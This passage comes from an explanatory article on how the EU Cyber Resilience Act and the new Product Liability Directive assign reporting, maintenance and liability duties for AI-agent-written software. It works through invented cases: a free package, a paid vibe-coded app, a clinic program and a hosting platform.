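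The reporting duty already applies, and it covers products that were on sale before it began. It concerns two kinds of event: attacks that exploit a vulnerability in the product, and severe security incidents, such as a break-in that lets someone slip harmful code into a release. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives these deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
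| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification |

The manufacturer must also tell affected users. A researcher's discovery of the endless loop in plain-dates would not trigger these duties, because nobody had used the loop in an attack. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty, unlike the duty to repair, continues after the support period ends.

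The reporting deadline runs only from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack. A manufacturer who keeps no logs and reads no email might never become aware, and would then have nothing to report. This gap should narrow from December 2027, when manufacturers will have to test their products and, where the risks call for it, make them record security-related activity.

Breaking the main duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 2.5% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. Authorities must consider a firm's size. Micro and small enterprises can be fined for missing the 72-hour deadline but not the 24-hour one.

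### Components and stewards

A manufacturer must take care that the components it uses, including free ones whose authors have no duties under the Act, do not make its product insecure. Depending on the risk, it might check whether a component gets regular security updates, look it up in a vulnerability database or run extra tests. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must fix the flaw in its own product, tell whoever maintains the component and share any code it wrote for the fix.

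That last duty could help unpaid maintainers a good deal, since many of them now receive reports without fixes. But it could also add to their work. If 50 companies use the same free package and find the same flaw, its maintainer might hear from each of them. The guidance limits this by excusing a manufacturer that can confirm the maintainer already knows about the flaw.

The Act creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to specific free software intended for commercial use and keeps it viable. It must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. If it is involved in developing the software, it must also report exploited vulnerabilities. ENISA says this reporting starts in December 2027, later than for manufacturers. The European Commission confirms on its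 open-source page that stewards face no administrative fines.

Low-use software will rarely have a steward, because an individual cannot be one and few foundations give sustained support to a package with thirty users. A company that sells one version of a program and gives away another has a steward's duties for the free version, according to Orrick, but an individual who does the same has no duties for it.

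### Four examples

Suppose the Act applies in full. The table shows where its duties would fall in four invented cases.

| Example | Who must maintain it | Who must report attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's package, written by an agent and free | Nobody | Nobody |
| Leo's paid, vibe-coded phone app | Leo | Leo |
| A clinic program that contains plain-dates | The company that sells it, for its own copy | The same company, if the attack works on its program |
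| A platform that hosts web applications its customers generate | Usually nobody under this Act | Usually nobody under this Act |

**The free package.** Ana has an agent write plain-dates and publishes it under an open licence. She earns nothing from it, so she is free to stop maintaining it at any time. This would still be true if she published regular releases or if companies that use the package contributed code or money.

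The Act is less clear about donations. It lists donations that exceed a product's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, but excludes donations accepted without the intention of making a profit. An agent can write forty lines for a few cents, so almost any donation would exceed Ana's costs. Orrick reports that under the guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to profit, even if the money exceeds the costs, unless people effectively have to donate to get access. Developers who publish AI-written packages may rely on this guidance more than others do.

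Leo has sold a plant-watering app to 200 people for €3 each, and it stores their schedules on his server. Over a five-year support period, the €600 he has earned comes to €120 a year to cover risk assessment, testing, repairs and record-keeping. The Act lets small firms use a simplified form for the paperwork but does not reduce the security requirements.

Leo could set a shorter support period if people are likely to stop using the app sooner, but it is unclear how he would show that for a new product. An update that changes what the app is for, or adds risks he had not assessed, can count as a "substantial modification", and the Act then treats the app as a new product. Adding a field where users type text might qualify, but changing the colours would not. If Leo's agent adds features every week, he has to judge whether each one qualifies, which is difficult for someone who does not read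 the code.

He could avoid nearly all of this by offering the same tool as a website, because the Act would generally no longer apply. His customers would still face much the same risks.

A company sells an appointment program that clinics install on their own computers. The program includes calendar-kit, which depends on the orphaned package plain-dates. The company must fix the endless loop in its program whether or not Ana answers. It could patch its copy of plain-dates, replace the package or write its own date code.

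The Act requires manufacturers to keep a list of a product's components, but the list has to cover only "top-level dependencies". The company could comply by listing calendar-kit alone, even though it is also responsible for flaws in plain-dates. It may then not know that plain-dates is in its product until the loop freezes a clinic's computer.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, the company does not have to report a flaw to the maintainer if the component no longer has one. The Act does not define when a component stops having a maintainer, and nothing marks plain-dates as abandoned, so it is safest for the company to write to Ana anyway.

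Other users of plain-dates may not benefit from the repair. The company must share its fix with the maintainer, but it does not have to publish a corrected package for everyone else. It must also publish information about vulnerabilities it has fixed in its own product, which could alert attackers to the loop while other programs still contain it.

When a hosting platform generates web applications from its customers' instructions and runs them on its own servers, visitors use them through a browser, so neither the platform nor its customers would normally have duties under the Act. A separate EU law on network security, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, covers cloud providers of medium size and above, but it is doubtful whether this law makes a platform responsible for a missing access rule in a customer's application.

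The legal duties change if customers can turn their applications into phone apps. A customer who markets an app commercially is its manufacturer. If the platform sells those apps in its own store, it is a distributor. It must check that each app carries the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product complies, and must stop offering any app it has reason to believe is insecure. If the platform sells the apps under its own brand, it has all the duties of a manufacturer.

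Merely hosting software on an open repository or package manager does not count as supplying it, which protects services like npm and PyPI. The Act is less clear about a business that writes the code, hosts it and charges a monthly fee. The status of the data is also uncertain. A cloud service designed by someone else is not part of the customer's product, but the access rules an agent wrote for the customer's app probably are. A customer who cannot program could therefore be legally responsible for rules they do not know exist.

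### Compensation for harm

The Cyber Resilience Act works mainly through inspections and fines. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union describes the two laws as complementary and says that a lack of security updates can make a manufacturer liable.

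The Directive treats software as a product however people receive it, including online. Leo could therefore avoid the Cyber Resilience Act by offering a website and still be liable under the Directive. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

It does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company can be liable for defects in the free component, but the volunteer who wrote it is not. Suppose a flaw in plain-dates prints the wrong appointment date and a patient misses urgent treatment. The patient might have a claim against the seller of the clinic program, but not against Ana.

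The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover a leak of private records by itself, which matters for vibe-coded applications because their most common flaw lets strangers see or change data. People whose records leak have to rely on data protection law instead.

### Duties on sellers

The best argument for putting these duties on sellers is that they can both pay for maintenance and decide what goes into the product. A buyer cannot see whether an app stores passwords safely, so a seller who spends money on security has trouble charging for it. A rule that binds every seller reduces the advantage of skipping security work. It also gives owners a reason to learn which security requirements to give an agent.

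Putting the duty on authors instead would probably fail. Ana would have no income to pay for five years of support, and she might not publish. The companies that profit from her code would then have to do without it or write their own. Exempting her is reasonable, but it means the Act helps keep plain-dates maintained only inside the products of sellers that depend on it. The Commission may set up voluntary programmes to check the security of free software, and companies that use the software could pay for the checks. Those companies are likely to choose packages they already know about.

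A more serious weakness is that the Act is hard to enforce against very small sellers. Inspecting 10,000 small apps for four hours each would take 40,000 hours, or more than 20 people working full time for a year. Many sellers would be outside the EU, and some would have vanished. The threat of a fine might deter Leo from leaving, but fining an owner who has already gone would not get the app repaired.

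App stores could do some of the checking, since a store that counts as a distributor must refuse products without a CE mark. But for most software, sellers assess their own product and apply the mark themselves, so a store that checks only for the mark would learn little about the code. The Act also provides for "sweeps", in which authorities in several countries check one category of product at the same time. These seem better suited to checking small sellers, because an automated test for one common mistake could cover thousands of extensions or apps with little effort.

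DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package Cyber* (2025), a paper from a trade association for technology companies, asks the EU to narrow the rules by dropping early warnings and excluding products that are inherently low-risk. Dropping the 24-hour warning would change little in Leo's case, since he cannot be fined for missing it. The exclusion is harder to justify, because attackers can use an unimportant program to get into a more important system. Having few users is also a poor sign of low risk if the product stores other people's records.

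The Act does not cover software that nobody places on the market. A clinic whose receptionist built an appointment tool, for example, is not a manufacturer under the Act. Data protection law still requires the clinic to protect its patients' records, but no rule requires anyone to support the tool for a set period or keep a list of its components. The share of agent-written software that falls outside the Act for this reason is unknown, but it could be large, because coding agents make private tools much easier to produce.

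### The United States

The United States has no comparable federal law for software in general. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as promising security that a product lacks, but it works case by case and often after the harm has occurred. People who suffer losses can sue under state law, although software licences usually try to exclude liability. In 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making companies liable for insecure software, but not the open-source developers whose components they use. This is close to the European approach, but Congress has not enacted it.

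The EU's rules depend on where a product is sold, so they can also apply to American sellers. If Leo lived in Ohio and sold his app to customers in Germany and France, he would have the same duties as a seller in Berlin. If he had no office, representative, importer or distributor in the EU, he would have to report an attack to the national response team of the EU country where his app had the most users.
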